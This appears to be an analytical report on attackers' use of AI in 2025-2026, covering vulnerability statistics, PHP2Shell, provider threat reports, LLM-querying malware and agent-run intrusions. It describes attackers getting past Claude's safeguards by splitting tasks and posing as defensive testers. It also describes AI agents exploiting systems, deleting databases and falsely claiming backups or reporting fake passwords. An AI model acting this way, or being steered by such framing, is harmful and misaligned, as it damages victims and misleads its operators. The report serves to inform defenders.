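An AI agent made by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and the first group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within seven days. The only known use of AI in this case was to find the flaw, and Mascellino notes that Google calls such cases an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

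Google also counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in 2026, including 782 in the frameworks that coordinate AI agents. It has confirmed attacks on only a handful of these flaws and has seen no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure. These records contain little evidence so far that attackers are exploiting flaws in companies' AI systems on a large scale.

### Twice as many flaws at a steady rate of attack

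By mid-November, the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), published by the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. In September, experts had projected 96,000 for the whole year.

According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that share, if the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 flaws, the number exploited also doubles, from 700 to 1,400. If AI had mainly added obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the share should have fallen by about half.

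Google counts far fewer exploited flaws, at 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck accepts reports of exploitation from a much wider range of sources, which probably explains most of the gap. Google's share has also hardly changed from 2025, when it counted 127 exploited flaws out of roughly 48,000, or 0.26%. In both counts, the number of exploited flaws has grown roughly in line with disclosures.

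Twice as many exploited flaws doesn't necessarily mean twice as much damage, because one flaw in widely used server software can harm more companies than hundreds of flaws in cheap routers. The added work for defenders is more certain. They have to decide which flaws to patch first, and on VulnCheck's figures, attackers will never use about 70 of every 71 new entries. The exploited share for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws disclosed in the autumn.

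### PHP2Shell

The release of fixes for two PHP flaws in October 2026 tested the fear that attackers would use AI to turn a patch into a mass attack within hours. PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, and the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, had been in it for more than a decade. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed bugs in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so the maintainers left them unfixed. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif, working with AI, developed working exploits and told the PHP Foundation, which spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on 21 October.

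*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that word leaked early and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Whittaker judged that the embargo still largely held, so outsiders may have learned that a serious flaw existed without learning how to exploit it. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon observed the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches. The attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

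After the release, attempts to exploit PHP2Shell multiplied at a rate consistent with the worst expectations. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes. It had counted hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the following day. Yet officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any succeed. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cybersecurity agency, as saying that his agency had been "expecting a much faster track of the attackers".

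Most of the many exploits available to would-be attackers were useless. About 10 hours after the announcement, the blogger Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, described thousands of published exploits that failed against an ordinary PHP server. Some worked only because the LLM that wrote them had also made the test server vulnerable, which their owners had not noticed. A few days into the episode, the security analyst Sanabria found that none of the public exploits he could assess worked. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) cites dozens of experts who said that no attempt had succeeded and that most published exploits needed ideal laboratory conditions.

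VulnCheck had seen the same problem before PHP2Shell. By mid-August 2026, its staff had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups published that year, about 40% more per month than in 2025. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) explains that fake AI-written exploits had become common for prominent flaws, but VulnCheck most often rejected entries because they contained no exploit code. A rising number of published exploits is therefore poor evidence that attackers have working ones.

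Skilled people did succeed. One researcher told CNBC that his team had built an exploit in less than a day. The security firm Trail of Bits also built one, which its chief executive said worked on standard servers under normal load. Trail of Bits and Calif both kept their exploits private. Everyone had the same patch to read and many had capable models, so success depended heavily on expertise.

By 26 October, a network of decoy servers run by a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit PHP2Shell from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had captured 35 successful attacks on decoys he had set up to be easy to exploit. There were still no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation or of mass exploitation. Palo Alto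 Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell but withdrawn the claim, and Sophos had retracted a report of a successful attack.

These dates show how much time-to-exploit depends on what counts as an attack. PHP2Shell's time-to-exploit is −4 days if the first attempt counts. If only a successful attack counts, the known decoy attacks put it at no more than five days after the patch. Neither figure includes the two years in which people knew of the bugs but not how to exploit them. AI's clearest contribution was on the defenders' side, in working out how to exploit them.

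On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls in attacks on targets in four countries and had breached a network linked to the US government. If that is right, PHP2Shell did cause break-ins, though on the scale of a targeted campaign. On 4 November, the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described an exploit that "ravages servers", a much stronger claim than those numbers support. Later that month, a related flaw reopened the same route of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026).

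In December, Irei was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of a mass attack doesn't answer that question. The largest hosts had patched before the announcement and other organisations took services offline, so attackers found fewer open targets than they would have without the alarm.

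## What AI companies and threat analysts see attackers doing with models

Incident timings and vulnerability records rarely show whether an attacker used AI. Companies that run AI models have more direct evidence, because they can read what a customer typed and link it to an account. Threat analysts capture malicious code and look for signs that a model wrote it, or that the code contacts a model while it runs.

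A model provider can't see what an attacker does on another service. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so one provider may see only part of it. Threat analysts have the attacker's finished program but not the requests that produced it.

AI companies and threat analysts cannot see what attackers do with models the attackers run themselves. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without a provider. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a suspected China-linked espionage group installed one inside cloud systems it had already broken into. This gave the group free computing power and kept its prompts away from AI providers' monitoring.

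Google has both kinds of evidence, because it runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant. Its threat analysts published editions of their AI threat tracker in November 2025 and in February, May and September 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish reports on misuse of their own services. All three companies choose which cases to publish, so their reports show what some attackers have done but not how common it is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse.

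*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to a count of what attackers do with models. It classifies the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Breakout time ends with lateral movement, so if other attackers behave like these, direct help from AI at that step could explain little of the fall in average breakout time. Scripts written with AI beforehand could still make the step faster. The sample is also not random, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify.

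Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk based on the attacker's intent and skill, the help the model could give and the possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may account for some of this rise. But the requests also changed. Searches for accounts inside a victim's network and automated data theft became more common, while phishing and malware development became less common. This suggests that more attackers were using Claude during intrusions, though the score does not measure how quickly they worked.

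### What attackers ask for

Researching a target can take a person hours of reading, which a model can do in minutes. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers asking models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a high-value target's computer. Google's analysts say such work used to require significant manual effort, but they don't estimate how much.

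The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group, which Google calls UNC6418, that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. "Shortly after", Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Google therefore had dates for both the research and the attack, which victims and their investigators almost never have, but it did not publish the time between them.

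Models save attackers time in drafting and translating phishing messages. The Iranian state-backed group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a reply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reports that a North Korean group used Gemini to write work excuses and requests to reschedule meetings in Spanish. The main benefit for that group may have been reaching people whose language its members didn't speak, which is a gain in skill more than in speed.

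OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links a model's user more firmly to an actual phishing campaign. The company banned China-linked accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and scripting, including one registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. This is good evidence that the user was an attacker, but it doesn't show how long the messages would have taken to write without ChatGPT.

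Attackers also use models to create and maintain fake identities. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* describes attackers traced to Iran who used Gemini to work out the lighting, camera angles and facial textures for realistic false portraits, instead of adjusting each prompt by hand as they once would have. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people running a covert influence campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage several social media platforms. Both uses replace repetitive work, but neither company measured how much.

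Attackers use models for coding help, from explaining other people's tools to writing whole programs. Asking for this help can also expose them. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, and Google used this information to disrupt the campaign.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about time saved in coding, arguing that capable attackers can now rebuild detected malware faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory". It describes a Russian espionage group, consistent with the one known publicly as Midnight Blizzard, that set up AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, to change and rebuild it until it was no longer detected. Previously, attackers lost time because someone had to rewrite a tool whenever defenders learned to recognise it. Anthropic does not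 say how long a rebuild takes with or without AI.

Google reports that the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits. Its analysts judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose agents examined the software of network devices around the clock. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of these may not work, since so many of the AI-written PHP2Shell exploits failed. The group did confirm several unknown flaws in a separate security program, using its own test environment. Anthropic does not say how many flaws the same people could have found in a month without Claude.

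Anthropic also timed some intrusions from start to finish. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, took about three hours to get from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment. Anthropic's summary mentions breaches completed in two to three hours. Attackers had reached similar speeds before. In Palo Alto Networks' cases from a period ending in September 2025, the fastest quarter of intruders stole data within 72 minutes. The comparison is rough because the victims and end points differ.

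The number of victims per attacker is more unusual. In one ShinyHunters case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours. In another case, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone tracked 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. Anthropic's investigators estimate, without a comparison group, that campaigns like these would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier. The cases are evidence that AI lets one person attack more victims, but weaker evidence that it makes each intrusion faster.

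### Malware that consults a model while running

In 2025, analysts began to find malware that sends a request to an LLM while it runs and then acts on the answer. Ordinary malware carries its instructions in its own code. Antivirus software can learn to recognise that code, and instructions written for one kind of device may fail on another.

Google found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025. It is a dropper, a program that installs other software, and its author wanted Gemini to keep rewriting its code so that antivirus products wouldn't recognise it. One version contained a request for a complete rewrite every hour. But in at least some samples, the author had switched off the function that would apply the new code. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not compromise a device or network.

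The Russian state-backed group APT28 used LAMEHUG, malware that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator. While the victim made pictures, it queried an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face for commands to collect details of the computer and copy documents. It ran those commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. This was the first time Google's analysts had seen malware query an LLM in a live operation.

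The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. The first reports described how PROMPTSPY used this to stay open in the phone's list of recent apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTSPY's operators could also give it other goals. Google had detected no apps containing it in the Play store by May 2026, and its analysis does not include a number of victims.

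Of the three programs, PROMPTSPY benefits most from using a model. Buttons appear in different places on different phones, so a fixed list of taps would often fail, but a model can read each screen. LAMEHUG benefits less because its developers could have written the same ordinary commands into the program. Leaving them out gave antivirus software less to recognise, but it probably made this step slightly slower because LAMEHUG has to wait for the model's answer. For all three, the likely benefit is better concealment or adaptability rather than speed.

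Malware that needs an outside model is also fragile. If the provider cancels the account or access key, the malware loses its source of instructions. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. A company can block or investigate a program that has no good reason to contact an AI service but does so anyway. The model may also refuse a request, return a command that doesn't work or go out of service.

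Attackers have tried to work around these weaknesses. PROMPTFLUX requests the latest version of its model, so it will keep working when Google retires an old one. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new access keys after infection. HONESTCUE, a program described in the February edition, requests pieces of code from Gemini that look harmless on their own, so a refusal is less likely. Google thought one person or a small group was still testing it. Attackers could avoid providers by installing a model on the victim's system, but capable models need more computing power than most infected computers have.

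### The zero-day that Google attributes to AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Prominent criminal groups were planning together to use it against many victims. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool that lets administrators manage computers through a web browser. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, such as a code sent to a phone.

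The attackers still needed a valid username and password for each account, so a mass attack would also have required many stolen logins. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and says finding the exploit early "may have" prevented its use. Google does not mention any victims or say how long the criminals took to find the flaw or write the exploit.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, though it didn't think the model was Gemini. Its evidence was mostly the style of the code. The script contained many explanatory comments, like those in a programming tutorial, detailed help menus and very tidy formatting. It also included a score for the flaw on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and Google's analysts concluded that a model had made the score up.

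The made-up score is the strongest clue. A flaw nobody has reported has no published score to copy, and a criminal has little reason to calculate one for a private tool, while LLMs often fill in such details. The comments and menus are weaker evidence because models learned this style from human-written code, and criminals who share a tool with partners have a reason to explain how it works. Together, the clues make it likely that a model wrote or edited the script.

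They are much weaker evidence of who found the flaw, since a person could have discovered it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google bases its case for AI's role in the discovery on the type of flaw. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second check, and LLMs are good at spotting contradictions between what code does and what its author intended. Older automated tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they would probably miss it. But people find logical errors too. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) later described AI's role in the exploit as "confirmed", although Google had presented it only as a belief.

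Some attack code contains stronger evidence of AI use than its style. COINBAIT, a fake cryptocurrency site in the February edition, loaded its images from Lovable, an AI service that builds websites, and contained a component specific to that service. Comments in the source code of CANFAIL, malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations, point out which blocks are unused. Google's analysts think the attackers asked an LLM for filler code to hide the harmful parts. Another program, LONGSTREAM, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times for no useful purpose.

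Judgements based on style can be wrong. An attacker can delete the comments to make a model's code look like a person's work, and analysts may mistake a programmer's tidy code for a model's. Google doesn't give an error rate for its analysts' judgements, so a count of AI-written malware based on style could be too high or too low. As more legitimate programmers use AI, these clues will also become less useful for identifying malicious code.

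### How attackers get access to models

Providers charge for heavy use and ban the attackers they catch, so attackers look for access that is cheap and hard to trace. In May, Google described software that registers accounts in bulk, gets past the checks on new customers and uses up one free trial after another. Other software combines many accounts, sometimes from several providers, behind a single connection, so the rest keep working if a provider bans one.

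Sellers on criminal forums also offer AI services, often by subscription. They advertised nearly every notable tool for sale in 2025 as helping with phishing, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Some sellers say they have built their own models. The sellers of Xanthorox advertised it as a custom, privately hosted AI, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it depended on commercial models, including Gemini, whose providers could monitor its use and cut off access.

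Some sellers also cheat their buyers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details to sell to other resellers. Stolen accounts and keys are a growing part of this trade. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that demand had risen sharply and average prices had more than doubled in 2026. Tighter checks by providers could also have pushed prices up.

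This market makes the providers' figures harder to interpret. One attacker may use hundreds of accounts, while one pooled account may carry requests from many people. Guru and colleagues count each banned account as an "actor", so their count of 832 may be higher or lower than the number of attackers. Pooling also spreads a single operation across accounts and companies, so each provider may see only requests that look harmless.

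### Ordinary productivity gains?

A sceptic could read these reports as evidence that attackers use AI much as office workers do, to search, write, translate and fix code, and that the more exotic malware is mostly experimental. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and that they did not gain new offensive capabilities from its models. Google announced in its November 2025 report that attackers were no longer using AI only for productivity, but it ended several of the report's case studies by describing the misuse as productivity gains. Two of the five malware programs it listed as using AI were experimental.

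Google's later editions added stronger cases, but each also had limits.

| Edition | Main new finding | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Malware that consults a model in a live operation | The technique was at an early stage |
| February 2026 | Clearer links between attackers' prompts and real campaigns | No "breakthrough capabilities" among state-backed groups |
| May 2026 | A zero-day exploit probably developed with AI | Google may have stopped it before use |
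| September 2026 | A mass theft of credentials, run largely by AI agents | No fully autonomous zero-day attacks on real targets |

The September case is the clearest example of attackers using AI for more than office work. After breaking into an organisation's cloud system, the attackers gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions. Their agents then scanned for targets, fixed errors and changed internet addresses with little human help. According to SiliconANGLE, the attackers stole thousands of credentials in under six hours.

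In *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, Mitchell (2026) says that the six hours included planning and building the campaign, which makes it one of the few published figures for the time from plan to attack. The figure excludes some preparation, because the attackers already had access to the cloud system and had written guides for the agents. Google's analysts also had no similar campaign without AI for comparison, so the case doesn't show how much time AI saved.

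SiliconANGLE reports that Google had seen no "fully autonomous attack pipelines" used against targets. Mitchell reports more narrowly that Google had not seen fully autonomous attacks using zero-days. The narrower claim fits the credential theft better, since agents ran much of that operation themselves.

When a provider says it has not seen attackers do something, that is weak evidence that nobody is doing it. As of February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found an advertisement for a criminal tool that supposedly created autonomous agents, but no sign of such capabilities in real use. Anthropic, which was watching different customers, had already reported in August 2025 that attackers were using AI models to carry out attacks as well as to get advice.

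Sceptics are still right that attackers have gained few new methods. Anthropic's September 2026 report attributes its cases to familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and says that the economics of attacks have changed instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summed this up as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Sceptics are also largely right about malware that queries a model, because of the three main examples, only LAMEHUG has clear evidence of use in a live operation.

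A productivity gain can still be a serious change if it makes attacks come sooner or lets one person do a team's work. The reports contain evidence of both effects, with better evidence for the second, but none compares similar attackers with and without AI.

The companies have commercial reasons both to publicise misuse and to play it down. A report about banned accounts shows that a provider is vigilant, but also that criminals find its product useful. Google has a further commercial interest because it sells security services. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models and points to their safeguards, but it would also have found none if attackers had evaded detection.

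Google's assessment changed again in November, when *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported a case that went beyond the limits Google had described two months earlier.

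## Intrusions carried out largely by AI agents

For more than a year before Google reported its November 2026 case, companies had been describing intrusions run mostly by AI agents. Anthropic published the first two well-known cases in 2025. Nearly every case had a person behind it, but the reports differ in how much that person still had to do, which steps were timed, and how the company knew that an AI was acting.

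### Two campaigns run with Claude

Anthropic's August 2025 report on misuse of its models describes an extortionist who used Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The attacker decided on the crime and gave the agent standing instructions. Claude Code then looked for weak points in remote-access systems, collected passwords and moved through the victims' networks. It also chose which files to copy, read the victims' financial records to work out what they could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

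Anthropic could read the exchanges between the attacker and the agent, so its account of who did what is strong evidence. Seventeen organisations in a month is more than one every two days, which is a lot for one person working by hand. But that number measures scale rather than the speed of a single intrusion, which may have taken hours or weeks.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the agents worked with less supervision. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and breached a few of them. People picked the targets and built a framework around Claude Code. They got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks and telling it that it was doing defensive tests for a security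 firm. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. It is unclear what the percentage measures. If it is a share of individual actions, it is weak evidence of time saved, because an ordinary password-guessing program also makes nearly all of its operator's guesses. If it is a share of the hours people would otherwise have worked, the campaign could become at most five to ten times as fast, because the remaining 10 to 20% would take as long as before even if the AI's share took no time.

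In the first version of its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The company soon corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. That is still faster than a person can type.

Claude also made false claims to its operators. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

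Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or fingerprints of their files. Defenders use these to search their own records for the same intruder. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic and the organisations it notified could confirm the campaign or judge how skilful it was. Kevin Beaumont, one of the critics, thought existing defences would probably have caught the open-source tools involved.

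Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* presents GTG-1002 as a sign that attacks are no longer limited to the speed of a human operator. The same article describes the AI as having "followed a script", and people wrote that script and approved the main steps.

### JadePuffer

In July 2026 Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported what it considered the first documented ransomware attack driven from start to finish by an LLM. Sysdig calls the operator JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) includes the technical indicators that Anthropic had left out and a timed record of the agent's work. The operator later used ransomware designed to destroy AI models.

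The agent entered through an old flaw in an internet-facing server that ran Langflow, a platform for building AI agents. The flaw let anyone run programs on the server without logging in. The agent searched the server for keys to AI services, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and copied Langflow's own database. It then scanned the internal network and found a file store that still had its factory password. The file store returned a response in an unexpected format, and the agent handled that format correctly in its next request.

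Its real target was a different machine, a database server that was also open to the internet and ran Nacos, a service that stores the settings other programs need to work. The agent logged in to the database as its administrator, but Sysdig could not determine where it got the password. It tried to take over Nacos through several weaknesses at once, including one known since 2021 and a default key public since 2020.

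One of these attempts went wrong, and Sysdig's record of what followed is the clearest published example of an agent correcting itself. The agent created an administrator account for itself, but the program it used to prepare the password probably returned nothing, which left the password blank.

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did | Seconds since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Created the administrator account | |
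| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in and failed | 12 |
| 19:34:48 | Tested two possible explanations at once | 12 |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and created it again by another method | 19 |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in | 11 |

Sysdig's headline figure of 31 seconds is the time between the failed login and the corrected attempt. The agent received confirmation that the correction had worked 11 seconds later, so the error delayed it by 42 seconds in total. Each step took at most 19 seconds, during which the agent had to read the previous step's result, decide what to do and write new code. CrowdStrike recorded a similar time, 29 seconds, for an agent whose first approach had failed, so this speed is probably typical of such agents.

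Clark writes that a person would have needed "much longer", which is plausible, but nobody timed a person on the same fault. If an experienced attacker had taken five minutes, the agent would have saved a little over four. An intrusion with 20 such faults would then finish almost an hour and a half sooner. That matters a lot to a defender who has hours to respond, but much less if the attacker spent a week choosing the victim. The agent also spent about eight minutes looking for a way out of the database software into the machine underneath, and Clark reports no success.

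After taking over Nacos, the agent encrypted all 1,342 of its configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Then it deleted whole databases. It wrote in a code comment that it had already backed up the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. The agent had generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but had not saved it or sent it anywhere. Unless the operator kept a log of the session, nobody could have restored the configuration items, even if the victim had paid.

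#### How Sysdig knows that it was an agent

Sysdig captured more than 600 separate pieces of code that the agent sent, full of comments explaining why each step was worthwhile and which databases would bring the best return. The comments show that a model wrote the code, but a person could still have read and sent each piece. The timestamps make that less likely, because a person would have had to approve a new diagnosis every 11 to 19 seconds. The agent also responded to a piece of ordinary text on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text, which a simple scanning program could not have done.

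Clark calls that text "planted". He also writes that a stolen password file landed "inside the jail", meaning a closed-off environment, and that the system logged it as captured. Real companies seldom plant text for intruders and record everything they do, so the Langflow server was probably a decoy that Sysdig ran, though Clark never describes it as one. If it was a decoy, the passwords and files the agent took there may have been bait.

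The database server seems to have been real. Clark describes it as a victim's production server, meaning one in everyday use. Sysdig saw the attack on it because the agent worked through the Langflow machine, so the evidence for the damage is mostly the agent's own commands and their results. Clark doesn't name the victim or include an account from its staff.

#### What the operator did

The security company Expel replied to Sysdig's report five days later in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026). Aaron Walton, an analyst at Expel, objected that many reports had overlooked the person who directed the LLM. Walton thought this person looked unskilled, because an extortionist who can't restore the data has nothing to offer in return for the ransom. He also said that the person hadn't provided a bitcoin address for payment.

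Sysdig did find an address in the ransom note, but it is a well-known example from bitcoin's technical documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data. If so, Walton is right in substance, and the ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address also works and has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may have controlled it. Sysdig couldn't tell which explanation was correct because it never saw the instructions the operator gave the agent.

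That gap also weakens the description of the attack as driven end to end by an LLM. Somebody chose to run the agent and may also have supplied the database server's address and password. Sysdig has good evidence that the agent acted autonomously once it entered the Langflow server, but almost none about what happened before then. The evidence also only half supports Sysdig's conclusion that ransomware no longer needs skilled people. An unskilled person apparently managed to destroy a company's data, but probably couldn't have collected a ransom for it.

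### Google's exploit_agent case

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a framework designed to attack new flaws, unlike JadePuffer, which relied on old ones. The group titled that edition of its tracker *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Two months earlier, it had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems of this kind.

Google's analysts found an AI framework called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It connected several AI agents to both commercial and locally run LLMs. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the framework continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it found a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically. Google said this was the first time attackers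 had automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop".

A person still had to build the framework, pay for or steal access to the models, and decide which applications it should watch. The phrase "fully automated", used in some headlines, therefore describes only the steps from patch to attack. Comments in the configuration file were in Russian. One was an instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like an AI assistant's advice to its user. If so, the operator also had a model's help in building the system.

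The server also held data stolen from victims, and Google's records of the victims suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The stolen data shows that the operator carried out real break-ins, but exploit_agent may not have been responsible for them, because the same server contained more ordinary tools, including scripts for guessing passwords and for removing other criminals' back doors. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes another comment that describes the framework as a "pilot".

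Neither Riley nor Markovic gives the time between a patch and the framework's first attack, or the share of its exploits that worked, though both matter. The PHP2Shell episode produced thousands of AI-written exploits that failed, and a system that runs its own drafts without review could quickly launch many useless attacks. Still, exploit_agent certainly removes the wait for a person to notice a patch, find time to study it and decide whether it is worth the effort, because a program that watches for patches can start at any hour.

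In late August, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software and used them as zero-days. After the flaws became public, researchers used LLMs to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, believes the campaign's operators used LLMs to build their exploits. At one victim, the attackers took control of the administrator account for the whole network within minutes.

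Those researchers were three days faster than the campaign. The campaign's operators may have needed the extra time to find targets and prepare the attack, or they may have started later. Several groups exploited the BeyondTrust flaw on a similar timetable, and nobody has reported that they used AI. Four days gives a company little time to install a patch, but that speed alone doesn't show that attackers used AI.

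### ARTEX and similar frameworks

Attackers can download agentic attack frameworks instead of building their own. These frameworks coordinate one or more AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses, and many began as tools for penetration testing, in which a company allows testers to attack its systems and report what they find. Markovic lists CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI among the frameworks attackers have used. One attacker used CAIRN in an intrusion in the American aerospace sector, and another ran a customised version of PentAGI from late August to early October to scan organisations across Asia.

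ARTEX has drawn the most attention. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, the user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands, run them and continue with little further input. ARTEX has no model of its own. Its components, which the FBI calls "super intelligence" agents, run on ordinary outside LLMs that the user connects. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems that analysts examined, particularly a cheap family from DeepSeek that readily complied when users described the work as penetration testing.

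According to the FBI, a developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026, and attackers had begun using it maliciously by August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts the release in August. The developer condemned the abuse, denied responsibility for it and took the program down on 8 October. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version remained on sale.

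#### The ConnectWise campaign

The ARTEX case with the best timing data is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through a supplier they trust. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group compromised ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their computers, and abused applications' login credentials to reach ConnectWise customers' Microsoft 365 systems.

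Microsoft found that the group several times went from "initial targeting" to privileged access in less than three hours (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). Unlike breakout time, this interval begins before the attacker is inside the network, so it is closer than most published figures to the time between intent and execution. However, Microsoft presumably started counting at the first activity it could see rather than when the group chose its victims.

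The three-hour figure describes the group's quicker successes, and Microsoft acknowledged that most of the targeting failed. The FBI's alert repeats the figure but appears to take it from Microsoft, so it isn't a second measurement.

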